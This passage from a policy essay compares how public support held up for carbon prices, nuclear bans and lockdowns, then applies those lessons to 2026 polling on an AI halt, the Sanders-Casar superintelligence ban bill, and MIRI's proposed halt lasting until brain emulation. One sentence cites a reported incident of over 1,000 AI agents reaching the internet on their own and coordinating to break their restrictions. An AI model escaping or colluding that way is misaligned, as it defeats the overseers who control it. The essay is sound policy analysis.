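Governments reversed four of the seven charges on carbon and driving, after roughly 2, 5, 6 and 17 years. They also reversed four of the seven nuclear restrictions, but those had lasted 8, 17, 22 and 22 years. We would expect this pattern if visible costs wear down support, since drivers pay a fuel charge every time they fill up, while the cost of not building a reactor rarely appears on anyone's bill. Another possible explanation is that a finance minister can change a tax rate in any budget, while governments make decisions about reactors only occasionally.

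Stockholm fits this explanation worst, because its charge was the most conspicuous in the table and support for it doubled. Switzerland also fits poorly, because its moratorium imposed almost no burden on people and support still fell by 13 points.

Experiments leave little doubt that cost matters to people when they compare policies. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout 2022) tested this in surveys of about 8,000 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in late 2018 and early 2019. Each respondent saw eight pairs of climate plans with randomly varied features and chose the plan they preferred in each pair. This gave 129,280 plans to analyze.

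| Monthly cost to a household | France | Germany | Britain | United States | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €28 | €39 | £15 | $53 | (comparison level) |
| Medium | €56 | €77 | £30 | $107 | −6 points |
| High | €113 | €154 | £60 | $213 | −17 points |

Each extra US$10 a month reduced support for a plan by about one percentage point. "Support" here means the chance that respondents picked a plan over a rival. They had to choose one plan from each pair, even if they disliked both, so average support is 50% by design. The experiment therefore shows how much a higher price reduces support for a plan, but not whether a majority would accept any of the plans.

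*Climate at what cost?* (2026), an experiment in five Western European countries, supports the same conclusion. People favored ambitious plans to cut emissions when the plans involved no trade-offs, but less strongly when they came with losses of income.

### Steady costs and rising costs

Most people in a 2020 study preferred a constant climate cost to a rising one, although governments usually assume that a burden is easiest to accept if it starts small and grows. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout surveyed more than 10,000 people in the same four countries. They described an international climate agreement with a certain average monthly cost per household and asked which way of spreading that cost over time people would vote for in a referendum. *Funding climate action policies* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020) reports that 58% chose a constant cost and only 12% a rising one. The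 others wanted costs that fell over time, or that rose and then fell. Most people preferred a constant cost even when it added up to 2% of GDP. In the random-choice experiment, people were also more likely to pick plans with constant or falling costs than plans with rising ones.

This is odd if voters are simply impatient. A plan that averages $107 a month over ten years could cost a household that amount throughout, or it could start at $17 a month and rise by $20 each year to $197 in the tenth. The total is the same, but the rising plan is cheaper for the first five years, so anyone who discounts the future at all should prefer it. People who chose the constant plan mostly said they wanted to budget and plan ahead. Some may also have doubted that a rising cost would stop where the government promised.

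France and Canada fit the finding well, since both had published schedules of increases that gave opponents something to organize against. The French survey took place in spring 2019, months after protesters stopped one of those increases. Sweden's carbon tax rose sixfold, which seems to contradict the finding, but Swedish governments cut other taxes as they raised it.

Australia is the main counterexample to the idea that constant costs keep public support. Its carbon price barely changed, yet it ended after two years. When a cost is constant, people pay the full amount from the first day, which survey respondents only have to imagine.

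### Endpoints

New Zealand's elimination policy, Stockholm's trial and the Swiss moratorium all had an end that people could believe in, and all three lasted until that end or close to it. But none had to last more than ten years, and the Swiss moratorium imposed almost no burden on anyone. Austria's ban fits this pattern worst, because it has no endpoint and has outlasted every other case in the table.

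Endpoints also can't explain why some carbon prices survived and others didn't, because no carbon price had one. The evidence that endpoints help comes mainly from the pandemic, when people were giving up things they wanted back. Austrians who have never had nuclear power, by contrast, aren't waiting for the restriction on it to end.

New Zealand's endpoint was also unusually easy to believe in. By the time Ardern tied reopening the border to vaccination, the vaccines existed and the government only had to deliver them. Unlike any restriction in the table, an AI halt lasting until emulation would have to wait for a scientific discovery that might never come.

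### Impatience or doubt

A long wait for the benefit could reduce support because people are impatient, or because they doubt the benefit will arrive. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and J. Scott Matthews designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. In February 2008, 1,067 Americans read a short brief about Social Security. It said the system would run into financial trouble, after which workers would pay $300 a year more in tax and retired people would receive $300 a year less. It also said a smaller tax increase and benefit cut, starting at once, would prevent this. The brief put the trouble 5, 10 or 40 years away, depending on which version a respondent got.

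*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) combined three questions about the plan into a scale of support from 0 to 1. The average was 0.40, so the plan wasn't popular. Support was 0.10 lower when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away. About half of that drop came between 5 and 10 years. The drop between 10 and 40 years was too small to distinguish from chance, though respondents seem not to have fully believed in the longest delay. Half of those who were told the benefit was 40 years away guessed that the trouble would start within 20 years.

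People also ignored the return on their money. When the costs and benefits were the same in every version, the plan paid about 15% a year over 5 years but only 2% over 40. Other versions increased the benefit with the delay to keep the return steady, but this made no detectable difference. Respondents noticed the delay but didn't want a larger benefit to make up for it.

Trust made more difference. Among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, delaying the benefit from 5 to 40 years cut willingness to pay by 18 points on a 100-point scale. The delay had no detectable effect among those who thought it wasted less. Whether people thought officials were crooked didn't matter, and neither did their opinion of the current Congress or president.

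That result needs some caution because the link with trust was clear only on the question about willingness to pay, and the 18 points come from a subgroup who had read nothing about the plan's chances of success. Testing several measures of trust against several outcomes will sometimes turn up a link by chance. Researchers also can't assign trust at random, so trusting people may have differed in other ways.

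A second round of interviews that summer strengthened the argument. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2012) concludes that much of the bias toward the present comes from uncertainty about whether a policy will work and whether politicians will stick to it. The study found little evidence that impatience played a significant part.

Surveys may slightly understate how much impatience matters. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that the usual measures tend to mix up people's attitudes to waiting with their attitudes to risk, and a poor measure of impatience will make it look unimportant. But other work suggests that delay alone isn't decisive. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?* asked people about policies whose benefits would arrive only after several elections, and found only a slight preference for quicker rewards.

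The difference matters a great deal for a long restriction. We can add doubt to the discounting formula used earlier:

present value = q × B / (1 + r)^t

Here q is a person's estimate of the chance that the benefit will ever arrive. Suppose she is perfectly patient, so that r is zero, but thinks there is a 3% chance each year that a government will abandon the plan. A benefit 40 years away is then worth 30% of its full value to her. If her estimate of the risk doesn't change, this rises to 74% when there are 10 years to go. But if 30 years of broken promises lead her to put the yearly risk at 12%, the benefit is worth only 28%, less than at the start, even though three-quarters of the wait is over. Impatience can't cause this drop, because its effect shrinks as the benefit approaches, but doubt can grow at any time.

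### What makes a promise believable

Reassurance doesn't do much. In the Social Security experiment, respondents who read that experts agreed the plan would work and that similar plans had gone smoothly were only 0.04 more confident in it on a scale from 0 to 1. When Douenne and Fabre told French respondents that they would gain from a carbon tax, most were similarly unmoved.

Changing who handles the money works better. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, start from the idea that taxpayers are sure of the cost but unsure that the government will deliver the benefit. In one experiment, they proposed raising the American gasoline tax by a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges, and randomly varied who would manage the work. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers were in charge than when Congress was.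 Among conservatives, support was twice as high with local governments in charge as with Congress. Because of the randomization, this is stronger evidence on trust than the Social Security study.

Jacobs and Matthews then tested different rules for handling the money. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (2015) reports that people were more willing to pay when the money went into a separate fund that the government could use only for the stated purpose. Handing budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials had little effect. Respondents apparently cared more about a guarantee on how the money would be used than about keeping politicians out of the decision.

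Voters could see what the money from Washington's carbon market paid for, as with the separate fund, while France's tax was closer to the opposite. Sweden is again an exception, because its carbon tax is 35 years old even though the revenue goes into the general budget. Perhaps Swedes don't need a separate fund because they tend to trust their government.

### Fairness

The table has no column for fairness because few of these cases have usable polls on it. The loudest complaints were often about fairness, as in the French fuel protests and the Canadian dispute over heating oil. Sweden's carbon tax is the hardest case to explain by fairness, because it survived even though companies outside the EU's carbon market paid a reduced rate for decades while households paid the full rate. Swedes may have found this reasonable or not known about it.

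Fairness between countries is easier to test. In the 2019 surveys, Bechtel and colleagues asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax in their own country. About 53% approved if their country acted alone and 59% if other major economies did the same. People who read about joint action were more likely to believe the costs would be shared fairly. They also worried less about energy prices, although the question included nothing about prices.

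Other countries' participation raised approval more when people were told the tax would work. When people read that experts expected the tax to prevent most of the damage from climate change, 57% approved of acting alone and 62% of acting together. When they read that it would prevent only a little, approval was almost the same either way.

Other countries' sacrifice also did little to make a heavy burden acceptable. In the experiment with pairs of plans, the highest domestic cost reduced support by 25 points if other countries paid very little and by 21 points if they paid a great deal, a difference of about a sixth. Plans did best when costs at home and abroad were equal. Respondents disliked high costs abroad about a third as much as high costs at home, whereas people hoping to benefit from others' efforts for free would have wanted foreigners to pay more.

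### Outside shocks

Outside the pandemic, governments reversed eight of these restrictions. Five of those reversals, in Canada, British Columbia, France, Italy and Belgium, followed a jump in energy prices or the cost of living. Such shocks clearly matter, but similar ones also hit Washington's carbon market, Sweden's carbon tax, Austria's ban, the last stage of Germany's exit and the Swiss ban on new reactors, and none of these has been reversed so far.

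Australia fits this pattern worst, since it repealed its carbon price without a comparable shock. Sweden also abandoned its deadline for phasing out nuclear power when there was no crisis, and Germany first extended its reactors' lives more than a decade before the gas crisis.

Other shocks strengthen restrictions. Chernobyl strengthened Austria's nuclear ban, and Fukushima kept Germany's nuclear exit from being delayed and blocked Italy's return to nuclear power. A restriction that lasts for decades will probably meet both kinds of shock. An energy crisis makes a nuclear ban more expensive to keep, while an accident reminds people why the ban exists. Which comes first is largely luck. If the Fukushima accident had happened three months after the Italian referendum rather than three months before, Italy might well have ordered new reactors.

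### Party competition

Austria's nuclear ban, Sweden's carbon tax and Stockholm's congestion charge have each lasted more than 15 years without a reversal. They differ in most other ways. Austria's ban mostly denied people something they never had, Sweden's tax raises the price of fuel, and Stockholm's scheme charges drivers for a benefit they can see while driving. But in all three cases the main parties came to accept the restriction, so voters who disliked it had no main party to vote for that opposed it.

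Among the democracies, France fits this pattern least well. The yellow vests belonged to no party, and the same government that planned the tax increases dropped them. China's government had no rival parties and still abandoned zero-COVID within three years. Street protest can evidently put some of the same pressure on a government as an opposition party does.

A more basic problem with this explanation is that it is nearly true by definition. A democratic government has to decide to repeal a law, so we will nearly always find a party that wanted repeal. Cause and effect can also run the other way. Stockholm's center-right parties accepted the charge only after it had worked and they could spend the revenue on roads. They would have been much more tempted to repeal an unpopular charge.

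Still, party agreement differs from popularity. Sweden kept its carbon tax despite widespread anger over fuel prices, while British Columbia lost its tax although support there had been higher than in most of Canada. Agreement can also end, as it did after more than a decade in British Columbia, and after about as long in Germany following Fukushima, when a large party saw an advantage in breaking it.

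### What short experiments leave out

The experiments help because they change one thing at a time, while in the historical cases many things changed at once. But respondents spend only a few minutes on a plan they will never have to pay for, so their answers don't show whether support would last through higher bills or two years of an opposition leader repeating a slogan.

Stockholm's residents came to support the congestion charge only after they had tried it. Even a perfectly designed survey experiment in 2005 would have forecast that support poorly, because it would have measured what people thought of a charge they had never paid. But experience doesn't always help a policy. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* notes that a new law doesn't always change opinion, and that other influences can cancel its effects.

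The Social Security experiment also compares how people view a 5-year wait and a 40-year wait at the outset. It doesn't measure how someone feels in the twentieth year of a 40-year wait, after several changes of government, when she may have lost the trust she started with. The closest evidence in these cases comes from a panel of Canadians whom researchers surveyed five times over only 15 months.

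### How much seventeen cases can show

Each of the five explanations either applies to a case or doesn't, which gives 32 possible combinations. There are only 17 cases, and most of the combinations never occur. Canada, for instance, had a visible cost, an exemption that looked unfair, an inflation shock and a determined opposition party all at once, so we can't separate their effects using the table.

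The cases also aren't independent. Three are from Sweden, two from Canada and two from Switzerland. British Columbia's tax ended partly because of the fight over the federal one, and a single gas crisis affected most of Europe's nuclear debates in the same year.

The cases are also included because they are famous. Repeals make headlines, while a restriction that nobody has challenged for 40 years tends to get little attention from journalists or political scientists. Including bans on leaded gasoline would probably have made durable support look more common, but those bans would have been easy cases because drivers soon had a substitute that worked as well.

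Different timescales are perhaps the biggest problem in comparing the cases. British support for lockdowns fell by about 20 points in eight months and then partly recovered, while Swiss support for a nuclear moratorium fell by 13 points over almost 13 years. These may be different processes rather than the same one at different speeds, because a lockdown disrupts daily life, whereas most Swiss people could go years without thinking about the moratorium.

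The cases still share a loose pattern. Visible costs made restrictions vulnerable, particularly when energy or living costs jumped, but they didn't end a restriction unless a government was also willing to drop it and could do so cheaply. A restriction could survive a good deal of public irritation if the main parties accepted it, and could remain in place even after losing majority support if reversal was expensive, as in Germany. None of these cases shows a public willingly bearing a noticeable and growing cost for decades in return for a benefit it couldn't see. Sweden's carbon tax comes closest, but Swedish governments offset much of its growth by cutting other taxes.

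## Public support for restricting AI before the costs are felt

No government has yet restricted AI in a way that greatly burdens most people. Polls about an AI halt are therefore like polls about a carbon tax that nobody has paid. They show initial support, which may rise or fall. Most of the recent polls are American, although a halt would need the agreement of several countries.

### What Americans said in the autumn of 2026

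Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the polling center AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% answered "too fast", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans giving that answer. The other two options, "about right" and "too slow", drew 27% and 8%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

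CBS News and YouGov had interviewed 2,051 adults a week earlier, from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that "very few think AI should be stopped completely. Rather, they say, slow down." Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China and AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs.

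Someone who wants AI to slow down and America to stay ahead needs China to slow down too. An international halt could satisfy both wishes, but only for people who expect China to honor it. In a poll from about 2024 by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI.

"Too fast" is a relative judgment, like the answers in Wlezien's thermostat model. People who would like AI to advance at half its present speed give the same answer as people who want it to stop. Two-thirds of the 2,545 adults polled by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos from 9 to 13 October made the same kind of judgment when they said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). We should expect both majorities to shrink once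 a government acts.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed in late September opposed companies building superintelligence. The pollster, the communications firm Bryson Gillette, described superintelligence to respondents as AI that outdoes people at almost any task, from doing science to winning arguments. This majority is smaller than the one that thinks AI is moving too fast.

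### How the alternatives change the answer

A respondent who says yes to a ban may want the ban itself or may only want some kind of action. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) helps separate the two because its respondents, 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026, had to choose between pairs of policies. The standards in its questions would have required companies to build in guardrails against extreme risks, such as AI that helps make biological weapons or evades human control.

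| The choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centers, or data centers without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centers, or data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

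A ban on more powerful AI won 63% of voters when the only alternative was leaving AI unregulated, but 21% when they could choose safety standards instead. At least 42% of voters therefore preferred a ban to no regulation but not to safety standards. Support for a local ban on data centers was firmer. It fell by 19 points, or a third, when guardrails were added to the alternative, while support for the ban on more powerful AI fell by two-thirds.

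In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, yet only 21% chose a similar policy over standards. The thresholds differ, since an AI can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people, but the question format probably matters more. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Agreeing with a cautious statement also required no trade-off, whereas choosing a ban meant giving up standards, which most respondents preferred.

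Mentioning China also shifts opinion, but less. After America's New Majority Project raised the prospect of Chinese leadership in AI, the share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%. In a Fox News survey of registered voters (Balara 2025), about eight in ten preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. However, the word "careful" is appealing, and the question didn't specify what the country would give up by being careful.

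Support for a ban can survive opposing arguments that people find convincing. CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, presented people with arguments for and against an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that restraint could give enemies an advantage, but 74% still favored the treaty at the end. Support for an AI halt may be less durable, because many civilians already use AI, while few would miss a weapon that chooses its own targets.

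### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that comes closer to an AI halt than anything in the AI Policy Institute's survey. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

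Within a week, the polling firm Data for Progress had asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the plan. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

The 68% support for this bill is compatible with the finding that only 21% preferred a milder ban to safety standards. Data for Progress offered no rival policy, and its question covered two measures at once. The pause would end when safety rules were in place, which is what people who prefer standards want, so the same person could support the bill in one survey and reject a ban in the other. The 68% therefore doesn't measure support for a permanent ban alone, or for a pause that lasted decades.

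The definitions in the bill could also surprise its supporters. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* counts any AI system as superintelligent if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A strict regulator might decide that some systems already in use qualify, and the new agency would then have to supervise their destruction. That would make the bill a phase-out as well as a moratorium, which people who answered a short poll question probably didn't have in mind.

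Several of the polls' sponsors have a stake in the results. Data for Progress works for progressive causes, and both of the bill's authors are progressives. The AI Policy Institute describes its mission in *New Polling* as educating people about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI", and it has a sister organization that lobbies for this. Its finding that people prefer standards to a ban doesn't go against its interests, because standards are the kind of oversight it wants. But CBS News has no obvious stake, and it also found little support for stopping AI completely.

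### Whether support has grown

Pollsters began asking about an AI pause in the spring of 2023, after an open letter called for one of at least six months. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 51% would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose one. YouGov had just found 58% to 61% in favor. Rethink Priorities suggests that the gap arose because its own wording was more neutral and mentioned that some technology leaders disagreed. This can explain only part of the gap, because 60% were still in favor when YouGov included a statement of opposition in one version of its question.

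Two years later, 64% of 2,000 adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute had led the campaign for the open letter. The three polls described different policies, so their results of 51%, 64% and 68% don't establish a trend.

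Answers to the question about speed have changed less. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives a baseline from 2023, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives figures for February 2026. The last column of the table excludes people who were unsure or didn't answer.

| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those with a view |
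|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | About 1% | 65% |

The share who called the pace too fast rose by 14 points between 2023 and early 2026, with no sign of a further rise by September. If anything, AP-NORC's figure is a little lower than Pew's would suggest, since almost all AP-NORC respondents picked one of the three answers, and some of Pew's unsure respondents would presumably have chosen "too fast" if pressed. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71% (Çelebi (2026), in *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*), so differences between pollsters are large enough to hide a modest change.

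The clearest shift in American opinion on AI came before the most alarming incidents so far, which fits poorly with the view that support for restrictions grows as incidents accumulate. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that by March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year before. Sanders' office lists several incidents from the following summer, including more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break their restrictions. Gallup also found that attitudes toward AI had improved for two years before they cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

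Incidents may still have changed how seriously people take the danger. In October, 33% told ABC News and its partners that the growth of AI posed a high risk of human extinction. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and that 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. The questions differ too much to measure the change, but the October result suggests that a third of the public is not indifferent to the danger.

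Jobs are a more common worry than extinction. In the October poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and CBS News found that people who expected job losses were more pessimistic about AI in other respects. A halt might disappoint voters who backed it to protect their jobs, because if it left existing systems in place, companies could keep using them to replace workers.

Whether support will last also depends on the young, who would live under a long halt as voters. Surveys disagree about whether they are less worried about AI than older people. AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60, and in the October poll 65% of under-30s said AI was bad for society, against 53% of people 40 and older. The AI Policy Institute found people under 35 the least worried group, with 41% more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. The questions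 differed, but the first two surveys deserve more trust on this point because they recruited their panels by random sampling, while the AI Policy Institute used volunteers from online panels. There is no strong reason to think that a halt would lose support simply because older voters died.

### A price, a length and the loss of existing services

None of these surveys told respondents what a restriction would cost them in money or how many years it would last. The closest any came to stating a cost was a poll in Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), in which 57% of voters wanted more oversight of AI companies "even if it means slower AI progress". In the same poll, 79% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release. Mentioning a cost may explain some of the 22-point gap, although the two questions proposed different policies. Slower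 progress is also a forgone benefit, and people who think AI is moving too fast may not count it as a cost.

In Canadian polls from 2021, support for carbon pricing was 32 points lower in the poll that mentioned paying $20 more to fill a tank than in the one that named no cost. A drop that large would cut support for the Sanders-Casar bill from 68% to 36%. The two Canadian questions differed in other ways, so this is only an illustration, but it is a reason not to treat 68% as the support a halt would have once people knew its cost.

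The length of a pause matters for a similar reason. Respondents who support a pause "until proven safe" may be picturing two years of testing or forty. In the German lockdown experiment, length reduced acceptance more than anything else, though the effect might be smaller for a pause in AI development, which is far less burdensome. Pollsters could test this cheaply by randomly assigning respondents to be asked about a pause of one, ten or thirty years.

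The restrictions proposed in the surveys are also mostly moratoriums. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's questions covered systems more powerful than today's, so respondents could expect to keep what they already used. A stricter limit would be less popular, because people can object to losing a technology even if they wish it had never arrived. In October half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but 57% called it bad for society. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that use of AI is growing while opinion of it worsens.

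### Shallow support or a firm demand

Canada's carbon pricing and Germany's nuclear exit each had about 56% support in 2021, before energy and living costs jumped. Over roughly the next two years, support fell by about 11 points in Canada and by more than 20 in Germany, though the German figure compares different pollsters' questions. Canadians were already paying something by 2021, so theirs isn't a pure case of support before costs. For AI restrictions, the starting figure matters more than the size of the fall. A 20-point drop would take support for the Sanders-Casar bill from 68% to just under half, but would leave almost no supporters for the ban that 21% preferred to standards.

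Support can also start low and then rise, as it did for Stockholm's congestion charge. But that charge quickly shortened traffic queues, and a halt would have no comparable early benefit.

There is a strong case that public support for an AI halt is shallow, because most people who choose a ban abandon it when standards are also an option. The case is much weaker for oversight in general. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the eight ways the AI Policy Institute asked about it, and polls by organizations with no stake in the answer also find large majorities for more regulation. Growing alarm seems to have increased demand for controlling AI without persuading most people that this requires stopping it. More people might support a halt if a serious incident happened while standards were in force, because they would already have tried the option they preferred.

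Elections can be used to check the polls, but so far only on data centers. In November 2026 voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centers or related equipment, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban in Ohio (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*). These were real decisions, but they are weak evidence of support for a halt. In an August survey by the same researchers, Americans were asked to explain their views on local data centers. 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while only 13% expressed distrust of AI and its industry. A town that refuses a data center also keeps its access to AI, because the company can build elsewhere.

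Neither party has adopted a halt as its policy. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and in the October poll 49% said the same. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that in August likely Democratic candidates for president were avoiding a position on a pause, while candidates for Congress from both parties had been quicker to back limits on data centers. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium on new data centers. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, yet 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders-Casar bill in a poll taken before most had heard much about it from their own leaders. Republican support is the figure most likely to fall if Democrats adopt the bill now that they have won Congress.

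## A decades-long AI halt that ends with brain emulation

MIRI's January 2024 strategy statement mentions emulation only in footnotes. The halt described in the main text would last until people understand smarter-than-human AI far better and can keep it from malicious or careless users. One footnote gives Soares's alternative, which is emulation or another way of enhancing human intelligence.

Soares's reason is partly that regulators would struggle to tell when AI development had become safe to resume, but could more easily judge whether an emulation works. According to another footnote, Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also think people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They would leave it to smarter people, such as enhanced emulations. On that view, the halt would continue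 after the first working emulation, while research that might end it got under way.

MIRI (2024) later said more bluntly that its objective was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The most detailed plan, from its technical governance team, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a halt lasting "potentially decades". Its possible conditions for lifting the halt include an alignment field with a years-long record of success, expert agreement that the field's methods work, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project, but not brain emulation.

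### What the agreement would ban

The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. It would limit the computing used in training, the process that creates a model from data. This computing is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations.

| Activity | Status under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Using existing models | Legal |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Legal without approval |
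| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal with approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Research toward more capable general AI | Banned |
| Narrow applications, such as self-driving cars | Legal |
| Clusters of more than 16 top AI chips | Legal only in monitored facilities |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing to train as the proposed upper limit allows. Companies could not train another model on that scale, but their customers could keep using existing ones. For users, the proposal is therefore a moratorium, though many AI researchers would lose their present work.

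Sixteen top chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough calculation, they would need about four years to finish a training run at the upper limit, so inspectors could concentrate on larger clusters.

The halt includes a ban on research because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After ten years at that pace, a training run that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 59,000 times less, and inspectors would have to search ordinary offices for it. Even if the ban slowed progress to 10% a year, the requirement would fall about 17-fold over 30 years. To hold capability constant, the halt would have to keep lowering its computing limit. If the thermostat account is right, this repeated tightening would reduce public demand for more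 restriction, as repeated increases in a carbon price would.

A late halt could also take away AI services that an early one would have left in place. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. If companies had already trained a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how companies train it. In the worst case, they might have to switch chips off.

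### How long emulation might take

To emulate a brain, researchers need to record the activity of its neurons, map the connections between them and build a computer model that fits both. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews two decades of progress on all three tasks. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of 95% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to individual connections is about a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole.

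Schons, who led that project, has since offered dates and costs, but calls them optimistic in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Each later step depends on success with the smaller brains.

| Emulation | Date | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | In three to eight years | $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | $1 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

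He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. A halt that began in 2027 would have to last a little over 20 years on his main estimate, or about 40 to 70 years with those delays. The Allen Institute, an American research nonprofit whose scientist co-wrote the report, likewise said in May 2026 that human emulation was probably a few decades away.

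Cost estimates in this field can fall quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that having people correct a map of the mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks a complete map could cost about $100 million, largely because software can trace neurons much more accurately and new chemical methods make neurons easier to tell apart.

But researchers need more than a wiring map to emulate a brain. Scientists published the wiring of a worm with about 300 neurons in 1986, and 40 years later nobody has fully emulated the worm. Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to record because they twist so much, and that small animals can be harder to study than larger ones. That is a fair defense of the method, but it also shows that researchers who have a map can still meet obstacles they didn't foresee.

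The late-2040s date is also for the first human model, which Schons expects to combine data from many brains and to lack any particular person's memories and personality. An alignment researcher's skills depend on what that researcher has learned, so emulating one would take a further advance, for which Schons gives no date. A halt that waited for emulated experts would have to last until that advance and then long enough for the experts to succeed.

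### How a halt would change the search for emulation

A halt could free money and people for emulation. If a human emulation cost $50 billion spread over 20 years, that would be $2.5 billion a year, far less than technology companies spend on data centers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so a few hundred recruits would matter. But investors fund AI because they expect to sell it, and emulation may produce nothing to sell for many years, so governments would have to provide most of the money.

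The halt would also deprive emulation researchers of help from more capable AI. How much this matters depends on what is slowing their work. Schons doubts that AI can speed up the whole process, because researchers still have to prepare and image brain tissue, and AI can't shorten the chemical steps. The agreement would allow narrow tools such as the AI that traces neurons. But a system far better than people at designing experiments might save years, and the halt would rule it out. We don't know whether extra funding would make up for that loss.

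The halt would ban the brain emulation work that is supposed to end it if regulators counted fitting a brain model to data as training. Running a human-scale model would take about 10¹⁹ operations a second (10 exaFLOP). At that rate, it would take 28 hours to use as much computing as the agreement allows for an entire training run. Regulators could exempt this work, but the Allen Institute lists better AI among the possible benefits of emulation, so a rival government might reasonably suspect that an exempt brain laboratory was building AI.

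Skeptics doubt that emulation would help much even if it worked. Schons estimates that the simplest human model would need 20,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, one emulated person would cost $40,000 an hour and might work no faster than a living one. Small errors in how the model learned could also leave it confused or change its character. Comparisons with cheaper, more capable AI matter much less under a halt, because nobody could build that AI. But on present estimates, governments could still hire a great many living researchers for the price of one emulation. The case for emulation thus depends on making it cheaper, faster or smarter, which would add to the wait.

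### The chance of lasting 30 years

Suppose the risk that a halt collapses is the same each year, and call it h. The chance that it lasts T years is then:

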